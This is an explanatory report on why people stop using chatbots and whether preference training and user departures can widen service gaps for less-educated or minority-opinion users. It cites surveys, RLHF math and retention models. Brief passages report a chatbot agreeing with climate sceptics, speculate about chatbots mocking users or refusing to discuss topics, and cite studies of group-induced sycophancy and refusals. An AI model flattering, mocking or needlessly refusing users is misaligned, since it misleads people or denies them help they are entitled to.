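A survey that asks only about current use groups people who tried a chatbot and stopped with people who never tried one. Adding one answer option separates them. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,488 people in Switzerland in July and August 2023. About 30% had tried ChatGPT but did not otherwise use it, twice the share who used it regularly (about 15%). These figures are now more than three years old, and someone who once typed in a question out of curiosity has hardly given up on ChatGPT.

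Trends over time show only the net change in AI use, not how many people stopped. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. That drop could mean that 13 in every 100 people started and none stopped, or that 20 started and 7 stopped.

One survey found chatbot use falling. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* describes a survey of 1,008 people by the site's parent company, Future, in which 30% didn't use chatbots, up from about 24% the year before (calculated from the reported relative increase of 24%). If both samples represented the same population, some users must have stopped. But Future surveyed different people each time, and larger surveys of American adults found use growing, so this is weak evidence that chatbots are losing users overall.

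No representative survey appears to have published the share of people who quit chatbots by education or by political opinion.

### Why non-users don't use them

For *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest is a major reason for 60%, while 54% worry about how their personal information will be used, 45% don't trust chatbots to be accurate, 29% don't know how to use them and 3% think others would judge them. Two-thirds think they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 21% think they are at least somewhat likely to.

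Distrust of accuracy is the only one of the five reasons that concerns the quality of the answers. A former user may have caught a chatbot making things up, and their distrust would be some evidence about the service they got. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have read about such errors in the news, so their distrust wouldn't be evidence of how well chatbots served them.

The best data on how reasons vary with education come from Spain, where the national statistics office, INE, asked people who hadn't used generative AI in the previous three months why they hadn't. Respondents could give more than one reason.

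| Education completed | No need | Did not know how | Did not know it existed | Privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than primary | 56% | 59% | 44% | 23% |
| Lower secondary | 65% | 49% | 30% | 45% |
| Upper secondary | 68% | 41% | 23% | 47% |
| University degree | 72% | 41% | 19% | 44% |
| Doctorate | 76% | 33% | 13% | 40% |

Non-users with little schooling were more likely to say they didn't know how to use AI, while those with more schooling were more likely to say they didn't need it. Non-use therefore looks less voluntary among people with less education, though a third of non-users with doctorates also didn't know how to use the tools. Age may again explain part of the pattern, because among non-users, 53% of retired people didn't know how, compared with 23% of students.

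Not knowing how to use AI tools looks like a bigger obstacle when surveys count minor reasons as well as main ones. In Eurostat's figures, which cover only people's main reason, 14% of non-users weren't sure how to use the tools and 64% felt no need for them. In Pew's survey, not knowing how was at least a minor reason for 55%. The two reasons also overlap, because people who don't know what a chatbot can do can't easily judge whether they need one.

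### People who want to use a chatbot but find it hard to learn

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 non-adopters, aged 20 to 67, in nine US states to find out what they want. Many would have liked to use a chatbot but found new technology hard to learn. One had a younger sister who had promised to teach them ChatGPT but never did. Another complained that nobody wanted to help. A third had dropped out of a nursing degree partly because they weren't comfortable with computers. Zhou and colleagues also point out that chatbots' long answers can be a barrier for people who speak English as a second language, and that some people struggle to type or to read on a screen.

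The interviews give a more hopeful picture than Pew's, in which most non-users aren't interested. Part of the difference probably comes from who took part, since people who agree to an hour-long online interview about technology are likely to be more curious than the average non-user. The researchers also showed them ChatGPT, which may have raised their interest. The interviews are good evidence that people with this difficulty exist, but not of how common they are.

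In a separate survey, Zhou and colleagues asked 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters to choose the three tasks that mattered most to them. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as adopters to choose physical tasks and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters more often chose writing and reading, creative work and finding their way around technology. In the interviews, non-adopters also wanted help with insurance, immigration and pensions that was suited to their circumstances.

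A care worker who spends her day lifting patients may reasonably decide that a chatbot has little to offer her, and in that case the chatbot hasn't failed her. But much of the work of caring for people is planning and coordination, which a chatbot could help with. One interviewee described scheduling mixed groups of pupils from two school grades as "a huge nightmare". If developers test their models mainly on essays and computer code, they may not notice how badly a chatbot handles a request like that.

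In the survey, people with professional degrees or doctorates were nearly three times as likely to be adopters as people without a two-year degree. This ratio can't be applied to the general population because the researchers randomly turned away some adopters, which makes differences in adoption look larger. They did this to get enough non-adopters, since less than 5% of the US workers they asked on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, had never used a chatbot.

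Suppose 900 of 1,000 graduates and 800 of 1,000 non-graduates are adopters. Non-graduates are then 11% less likely to be adopters. If the researchers keep every non-adopter but only one adopter in ten, the sample has 90 adopters among 190 graduates (47%) and 80 among 280 non-graduates (29%). Non-graduates now appear 40% less likely to be adopters. The direction of the gap is right and agrees with the surveys by Verasight and Eurostat, but its size depends on how many adopters the researchers turned away.

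Zhou and colleagues count occasional users as non-adopters, so some of those who find chatbots hard to use may have tried one and largely given up. The study also probably missed the people who find computers hardest to use, since everyone in it could use the internet.

### From disappointment to an intention to stop

Researchers use the term "discontinuance" for giving up a technology. Their most common explanation is that users feel dissatisfied when a technology falls short of what they expected, which makes them more inclined to stop using it. A user who expects fluent, accurate help from a chatbot and gets less is therefore more likely to quit than one who gets the help they expected.

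On this theory, two people can get identical answers and only one will stop using the chatbot. If Ray expects the chatbot to do a lawyer's job and an office manager expects a rough first draft, the same mediocre letter will disappoint only Ray. A group could therefore quit more often because it had higher hopes, or stay with a poor service because it never expected much.

*Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English (AI-IDLE)* (Du and He, 2026) tested a version of this theory on 746 Chinese university students who used AI to learn English in their own time. The students rated their agreement with statements about their expectations, feelings and plans. With dissatisfaction held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on frustration scored, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher on intention to stop. The corresponding figure for dissatisfaction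 was 0.31.

Students were more dissatisfied and frustrated if the AI had fallen short of their expectations, if they found it hard to use, or if they worried about risks such as errors and loss of privacy. Unmet expectations and difficulty were about equally linked to the intention to stop, and worry about risks was linked less strongly. This fits what Zhou and colleagues heard in their interviews. People could still stop using a chatbot that answers well if they find it too much effort.

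Du and He conclude that frustration matters more than dissatisfaction, but their data don't establish this. The difference between 0.36 and 0.31 is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. And in the published questionnaire, one of the three statements measuring dissatisfaction is identical to one of the three measuring frustration.

Teachers' intention to stop using generative AI was more strongly linked to anxiety about AI than to satisfaction. In *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers*, Du, Chen and He (2026) surveyed 256 schoolteachers who had used generative AI in their work. An increase of one standard deviation in anxiety was associated with an increase of 0.46 standard deviations in intention to stop, while the same increase in satisfaction was associated with a decrease of 0.32. Made-up information had the strongest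 link to anxiety (0.34), followed by not understanding how the AI produces its answers (0.25) and concern about pupils' privacy (0.21).

Both studies measured intentions at a single moment, and neither checked whether anyone stopped. The statements about stopping also included plans to use AI less, so a high score doesn't always mean a plan to quit. A person in a bad mood might agree with every negative statement, which would strengthen the links between answers even if none of the feelings caused another. Everyone in the samples was a university student or a schoolteacher, so the studies can't show why people who left school early give up.

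Stopping may not be permanent. *Why Learners Drift In and Out* (2026) surveyed 632 Chinese university students about intermittent discontinuance, in which learners stop using AI for a while and later return. A student who uses a chatbot only before exams could easily go three months without it, and Eurostat would then count them as a non-user.

### Leaving a chatbot that gives good answers

Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with its answers. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the introduction of advertising and to $25 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent. It argues that switching takes ten seconds because rival products are at least as good. The person who posted it sympathised with the boycott but disclosed that their organisation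 still used OpenAI's model in a medical tool.

The QuitGPT campaign grew quickly at the end of February, just after Pew had finished its survey, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models. According to Euronews (2026), QuitGPT warned of killer robots and mass surveillance and recommended alternatives including Claude, Gemini and the privacy-focused Lumo. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported the campaign's claim that 2.5 million people had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. That count includes people who may not have left, and 2.5 million is only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

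App data are better evidence that some people left. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that US users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

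These percentages don't show how many people left, because the reports don't give the number of deletions on an ordinary day. Someone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser, and someone who downloads Claude may keep both. Those who did switch still use a chatbot. A comparison of how many people with different political views left ChatGPT that week would probably have reflected their opinions of the Pentagon more than the quality of the answers they received.

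Most reasons for leaving are ordinary. In Future's survey, 32% of respondents worried about privacy, 31% preferred dealing with people, 26% feared becoming too dependent on AI, 11% worried about its effect on the environment and 10% opposed AI in principle. People may also stop when a free trial ends, a job search succeeds or a course finishes. Pew didn't include price among the reasons it offered non-users, but price could easily contribute to an education gap, since a graduate's employer may pay for a subscription that a warehouse worker would have to buy himself.

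### When a difference in quitting would point to worse service

Suppose a survey found that 30% of people without a degree stopped using chatbots within a year of first trying one, compared with 15% of graduates. That would be a good reason to suspect that chatbots serve people without degrees less well, since people seldom give up something that helps them. But they might also have quit because they had fewer tasks that suited a chatbot, had expected more, or had nobody to show them how to use it.

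As an inexpensive first step, Pew could ask survey respondents who don't use chatbots whether they ever used one regularly and, if so, when and why they stopped. Publishing the answers by education and by opinion on particular issues would give the first reliable estimate of who quits, though people don't always remember their reasons accurately.

To learn whether bad answers made people leave, researchers would have to follow new users over time. They would record each person's schooling and expectations, collect the conversations with permission, and have experts check the answers. They would also ask those who stopped whether they had switched to a rival or later come back. With about 900 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between quitting rates of 20% and 15%. If people with less schooling quit more often, and had received worse answers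 to similar requests before quitting, the worse answers would be the likely reason.

Researchers could test the causes more directly by randomly offering some newcomers an hour of personal help and seeing whether they quit less often than the rest. If the help reduced quitting mainly among people with less schooling, difficulty learning to use the chatbot would be part of the cause. The chatbot could then be at fault for being hard to use, even if it gave everyone equally accurate answers.

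For people with minority opinions, researchers would also need to know what was said in the last few conversations. They could then tell a climate sceptic who left after a correct and polite answer from one who left after the chatbot mocked him or refused to discuss the subject. A chatbot that agrees with sceptics, as Grok 4.3 sometimes did in Timoneda's audit, might keep them longer than one that tells them the truth, so a low quitting rate wouldn't prove that sceptics are well served.

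## Whether training on the average user creates the gap and departures widen it

If the people a chatbot serves badly quit more often than others, a developer that trains on users' feedback would get less of it from their group, and the next version might suit the members who stay even less. But a small group can be served badly before anyone leaves, because preference training usually combines everyone's ratings into a single score for each answer.

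### How a majority of raters can decide every answer

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to a question and 20% prefer answer B. In standard RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model, a program that scores answers according to how much raters are likely to prefer them. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

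where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Dividing this by the probability that a rater prefers B gives e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39.

The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without the penalty the model would always give the higher-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. With the penalty, the best the model can do satisfies

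π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives an answer, π is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. With an 80–20 split, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(1.39/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A if the starting model gave both answers equally often.

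| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The right-hand column shows a common setting. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.1 a common default in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum. Real models don't fully reach that optimum, partly because developers stop training early. Still, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

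Training on pooled ratings can also fail the majority, because the result depends on the starting model. If the starting model is 99 times as likely to give B as A, then at β = 1 the trained model gives A only about 4% of the time, even though 80% of raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and found that the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is the reason, since every extra word makes an exact answer less probable.

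### What a pooled score leaves out

Ray and a law graduate both type "can my employer take money from my pay?" Ray wants three plain sentences, and the graduate wants the statute and its exceptions. The reward model receives the same question in both cases, so it can't learn that the two people want different answers. The difference between them is hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input.

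Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college applications and learns from its customers. If 80% of them come from high-income families, most will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose each low-income student gains 100 points from the information and everyone else loses 1 point in wasted time. Among 100 students, including it would produce a net benefit of 20 × 100 − 80 × 1 = 1,920 points, but 80 of them would prefer answers without it. Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

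However, the majority's favourite answer can lose to one that suits most people fairly well. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters compare random pairs from a larger set of answers, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the others. Suppose 55% of raters like a detailed answer best, a plain one second and a vague one least, while the other 45% like the plain one best, then the vague one, then the detailed one. The detailed answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average. The plain one wins 72.5% and ranks first, because 45% of raters prefer it to the detailed answer and all of them prefer it to the vague one.

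Pooling ratings harms users when they want different things and their requests don't show it. If Ray adds "in simple words", the reward model can learn that such requests call for plain answers, and the graduates' ratings no longer count against him. Knowing to add those words is part of AI fluency. Pooling doesn't explain why a model would give less educated users wrong answers to science questions, since people of every background presumably want correct ones. There would have to be another cause, such as raters who mistake popular errors for facts.

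The effect of pooling raters' preferences on people with minority opinions depends on the question. If 80% of raters prefer an accurate account of global warming, pooling makes the chatbot more reliably accurate, and climate doubters lose only an answer that would have misinformed them. If raters split 80% to 20% on whether abortion should be legal, pooling would make the chatbot give the majority's answer almost every time.

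### How much raters differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, saw up to four models' replies to their first message, and rated each reply from "terrible" to "perfect".

Participants agreed much more about facts than about values. Beforehand, they rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent and helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of it reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with widely spread answers. Differences also persisted between people who had asked the same thing. One cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

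In the representative US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's top choice among the four. That is above the 25% expected by chance, so people shared some preferences, but more than half would have preferred a different model. Rankings also varied by region. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Petrova and colleagues found similar shifts by age in newer models. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

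Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. With a panel of 100 white Americans, average ratings across the population were slightly better than with a representative panel of 100, but people who weren't white were worse off. The panels chose between finished models, so the simulation didn't test what training on those ratings would do.

Imai and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on PRISM's ratings and on another collection, then checked how strongly it favoured the answers that raters in each education group had chosen. In both collections, the model tended to match the choices of education groups with few raters less well than average. This is the most direct evidence that preference training can disadvantage an education minority, but it is limited. PRISM's participants were more educated than the general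 public, and a group with few raters isn't necessarily one with little schooling. The tests also used only 425 examples from each collection, which leaves very few for the smallest groups.

### Training that gives smaller groups more weight

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the answers. Their first version made one small model write near-gibberish, because most strings of words are meaningless and the new term encouraged those too. A second version applied the change only to answers the starting model was reasonably likely to give. It brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did.

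Matching the split doesn't give each person the answer they want. If the chatbot always gives A, 80% of users get their preferred answer. If it gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, regardless of who is asking, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% do. Ray and the law graduate would each get the plain answer one time in five, though only Ray wants it. On a factual question where 20% of raters prefer a false answer, the chatbot would be wrong 20% of the time. The method makes most sense for questions of value, or for requests where variety is useful, such as story ideas.

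Another approach is to find where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on ratings from people told to prefer helpful answers and people told to prefer harmless ones. The text itself could explain 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they kept the two sets apart, but only 53% when they mixed them. The method can therefore detect a conflict between raters that nobody has labelled. A developer could use that warning to make the chatbot ask Ray how much detail he wants.

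Imai and colleagues let β vary during training instead of fixing it at 0.1, so that the model learns less from weak or ambiguous preferences and more from strong ones. On PRISM, their method improved the average fit across groups without reducing the average across comparisons. These two averages can differ a lot. If 90 comparisons from one group have a fit of 2 and 10 from another have a fit of 0, the average is 1.8 across comparisons but 1 across groups. The method doesn't require data on which group anyone belongs to, which is useful because chatbot companies rarely know their users' schooling.

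Other methods do need that information. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) present a method that minimises the error of whichever group the model fits worst. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with large errors, so the model learns more from them. They tested it on a small Google model, Gemma 2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it improved results for the worst-fitting country and narrowed the gaps between countries. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst-fitting group can lower average performance.

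Methods that protect groups can still overlook minorities within them. Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular answer as the correct one, so a view held by 40% of Nigerians counted as wrong for Nigeria. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own training data. It also reports that the same amount of training benefited some groups more than others, and that the effect on the model's sycophancy differed by group. A developer who checked only whether the model matched each group's opinions would miss the changes in sycophancy.

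These methods are easier to apply to education than to opinions, because a person's schooling is the same for every question, while the developer would need separate opinion labels for each issue. On factual questions, the group the chatbot fits worst may be the one that rejects the facts, so the algorithm would train the chatbot to agree with that group.

### What happens when badly served users leave

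Pooling needs only a minority that prefers something different. Departures could make that minority smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a company that retrains its system in rounds on data from its current users. The size of each group changes according to

n(next round) = n × s + b,

where n is the number of users in the group now, s is the fraction who stay, and b is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the system's error rate for that group rises. If s and b remain constant, the group settles at b/(1 − s) users.

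Suppose 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group join each round. The system makes errors for 10% of majority users and 30% of minority users, and the same percentages leave each round. The majority settles at 900/0.1 = 9,000 users and the minority at 100/0.3, or about 333.

| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
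| 2 | 1,710 | 170 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3,686 | 277 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 5,862 | 324 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 7,906 | 333 | 4.0% |
| Eventually | 9,000 | 333 | 3.6% |

The departures also make the company's figures look better. The average error rate is 12% for newcomers but 10.7% for the users the company has at the end, because so many of the badly served have left.

So far the company hasn't retrained the chatbot. If it now trains a new version on its current users, the minority will provide 3.6% of the data instead of 10%. If this raises the minority's error rate to 40% and lowers the majority's to 9%, the groups will settle at 250 and 10,000 users, and the minority's share will fall to 2.4%. The share can't reach zero while newcomers keep arriving, because even if every minority user left after one round, 100 new ones would replace them.

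A group can also start as the majority and end up outnumbered. If each round 600 people without degrees and 400 graduates join, while 30% of all users without degrees and 10% of all graduates leave, the company's user base levels off at 2,000 people without degrees and 4,000 graduates.

### Why a fair start may not last

Hashimoto and colleagues show that even a system that starts by treating two groups of the same size equally can become unfair over time. In their simplest example, people in one group want the number 1 and people in the other want −1, but the system must give everyone the same number. A person's error is the squared distance between that number and the one they want. When the groups are the same size, answering 0 gives the smallest average error, and everyone has an error of 1.

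If chance makes the first group 51% of users, the best average answer moves to 0.02, and the errors become 0.96 for the first group and 1.04 for the second. More of the first group stays, so the next answer moves further towards 1. If the fraction who stay is e^(−error), the difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% a round at first, and the answer never returns to 0 by itself. The system ends up serving one group better and the other worse, although the two started out equal in size and equally hard to serve.

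Some fair starts are stable. If people leave much faster, so that the fraction who stay is e^(−2 × error), the difference shrinks by about a third each round, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and soon outnumber the users left from earlier rounds. A young, fast-growing product may be in a similar position, because most of its users haven't had much chance to leave.

### Protecting users whose group nobody knows

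Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization, which trains a system to do well on the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. The developer chooses the smallest share of users a group can make up and still be protected. That share limits how far the algorithm can reweight the data, and the algorithm minimises the error under the worst reweighting within that limit.

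The algorithm ignores errors below a threshold and squares the amount by which larger errors exceed it. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.4 counts as 0, an error of 0.7 as 0.04 and an error of 0.9 as 0.16. The system therefore gains most by fixing its worst failures, whoever they affect, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's schooling or opinions. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training usually began to fail one of them after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept its accuracy at around 80%.

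The researchers also tested the method on people, with a program that suggests the next word of a tweet. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets in varying mixtures of African American English and standard American English. A thousand online workers each used one version to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

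For people retyping the African American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who said they would continue from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both for standard English. If people acted on those answers, halving the share who leave from 30% to 15% would eventually double the number of users in the group. But nobody in the experiment could come back or quit, so the researchers simulated the later rounds by feeding the survey answers into their model. The workers were also retyping assigned tweets, so their own dialect may have been different.

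This kind of training would be harder with chatbots. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker can create a cluster of large errors that looks just like a badly served minority. A set of mistaken ratings can look the same, and so can a group of users who reject correct answers, if a company counts every thumbs-down as an error.

### Fairness rules that don't address why people leave

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that accepts or rejects people from two groups, whose members stay or leave depending on how it treats them. Under fairly general conditions, once a group's share of users begins to fall, it keeps falling. Some common fairness rules can speed up this loss.

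They compared several rules. One used the same cutoff for both groups, another accepted the same proportion of each, and a third accepted the same proportion of unqualified people from each. When people left because of errors, all three rules let one group dominate in simulations, sometimes even when more newcomers came from the other group. A fourth rule, which gave both groups the same error rate, kept each group's share in line with its share of newcomers.

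A rule therefore has to equalise whatever makes people leave. If school-leavers quit a chatbot because its explanations are hard to follow, making it refuse everyone's questions equally often won't keep them. Keeping each group's share of users stable isn't enough either. In the earlier example, a company could equalise errors by raising the majority's rate to 30%. The minority would recover its 10% share but still have only 333 users, and the majority would shrink from 9,000 to 3,000. Zhang and colleagues had no data on real departures. They tested the rules on invented data and a well-known set of income records, and assumed how people would react in both cases.

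### Whether chatbots lose the data when they lose the user

The retention model assumes that a system learns only from its current users, but chatbots also learn from web text and paid raters. A person who stops using ChatGPT doesn't remove their old forum posts from the web, so the text used for initial training stays much the same. Paid raters also keep working. They may be a skewed group, since nearly all the online workers who often do this kind of work have used chatbots, but a constant skew would produce a gap without widening it.

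Feedback and usage logs shrink when people leave, and the lost data may be hard to replace. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse revision. If Ray stops telling a chatbot that its answers are too complicated, a developer may not be able to rely on another model to notice the problem.

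Companies may learn little from users like Ray even before they leave. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed people who had sent feedback through ChatGPT, concludes that ChatGPT's interface encourages quick individual comments on performance and discourages users from discussing problems as a group. If Ray gives an answer a thumbs-down, the company can't tell from that alone that the answer was too hard to read, or that other school-leavers have the same trouble.

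If users with minority opinions leave, a chatbot could even become more accurate. For example, if climate doubters leave because the chatbot contradicts them, the remaining feedback will contain fewer votes for false answers. But it will also contain fewer complaints from the people most likely to notice when the chatbot is condescending to doubters, so its answers to them could become more accurate and less polite.

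### The case against a runaway loop

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining is more stable than many people fear. His example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which makes people watch them more. The outcome therefore depends partly on the site's own prediction and partly on a stable signal, such as the quality of the video. If the training includes a penalty on large predictions, each new prediction is

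f(next) = (a × q + c × f) / (1 + d),

where f is the current prediction, q is the video's quality, a is how strongly quality affects viewing, c is how strongly the site's own prediction affects it, and d is the size of the penalty. Suppose a is 0.1, c is 2 and d is 3. The site's influence is 20 times that of quality, but each round of retraining still halves the effect of the starting prediction, and f settles at 0.05 × q. The predictions are too small, but they rank the videos correctly.

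Hardt also proves that the best prediction for any particular case doesn't change when the mix of users does, provided that every kind of case still appears. If the share of users who write like Ray falls from 10% to 3.6%, the best answer to his kind of message stays the same. This is compatible with Hashimoto and colleagues' result because the two assume different kinds of system. Hardt's system can treat each case separately and has unlimited data. In the example with 1 and −1, the system had to give everyone the same number, so any gain for one group was a loss for the other.

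A modern chatbot is closer to Hardt's assumptions when a message reveals what the user needs, because it can make its answer as plain or as technical as the question. Losing a group of users would then mainly leave it with less data about that group. When Ray and the law graduate type identical words, the chatbot is closer to the system that can give only one number, and the size of each group matters.

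Even then, departures may add little to the effect of pooling. Suppose 10% of users want the plain answer, the chatbot trains on all users' ratings, and its starting model gave both kinds of answer equally often. At β = 0.1, it gives the plain answer about once in 3.5 billion replies, so shrinking the group to 3.6% of users makes no practical difference. At β = 1, the same change cuts the plain answer from 10% of replies to 3.6%. Departures matter most when they turn a majority into a minority. Suppose 60% of newcomers have no degree and want plain answers, while graduates want the other kind. If those without degrees quit three times as fast as graduates, their share of users would fall to a third. At β = 0.1, the plain answer would then drop from 98% of replies to 0.1%.

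### Whether anyone has measured the loop

No published study appears to have traced the whole feedback loop in a deployed language model. Such a study would have to show that a group got worse answers, that it left for that reason, that the company lost training data as a result, and that the next version served the group worse.

Researchers have begun to study parts of this process. *RAW* (2026) sets out a way to estimate from chat logs how often a refusal makes someone stop replying, by comparing conversations that began with similar requests. It doesn't measure whether people stop using the tool altogether, and its data don't include users' schooling or opinions. *State of AI* (2026) follows users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and finds that some stay with the model that first solved their problem. Some people who left DeepSeek's models later came back, which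 an analysis that treats departures as permanent would miss.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to the data that companies might train on. It examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of vulnerability among these users became more common, and the researchers suggest that new models may change who uses Claude and who gives feedback. They couldn't tell whether the mix of users had changed or people had become more willing to talk about their troubles. If the mix did change, the share of vulnerable users grew, whereas the retention model predicts that it would shrink if Claude served them worse.

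*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used WildChat to look for a different loop, in which people and models reinforce each other's ideas. It measured the variety of ideas in users' conversations across successive versions of ChatGPT. Variety could fall without anyone leaving, so this kind of evidence can't show whether a badly served group is disappearing.

The limited evidence from successive models doesn't suggest that the gap keeps growing. In the reading-level tests by Akpinar and colleagues, the average gap was about half as large in Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic presumably changed many things between the two models, so departures could have widened the gap slightly while other improvements more than offset the effect.
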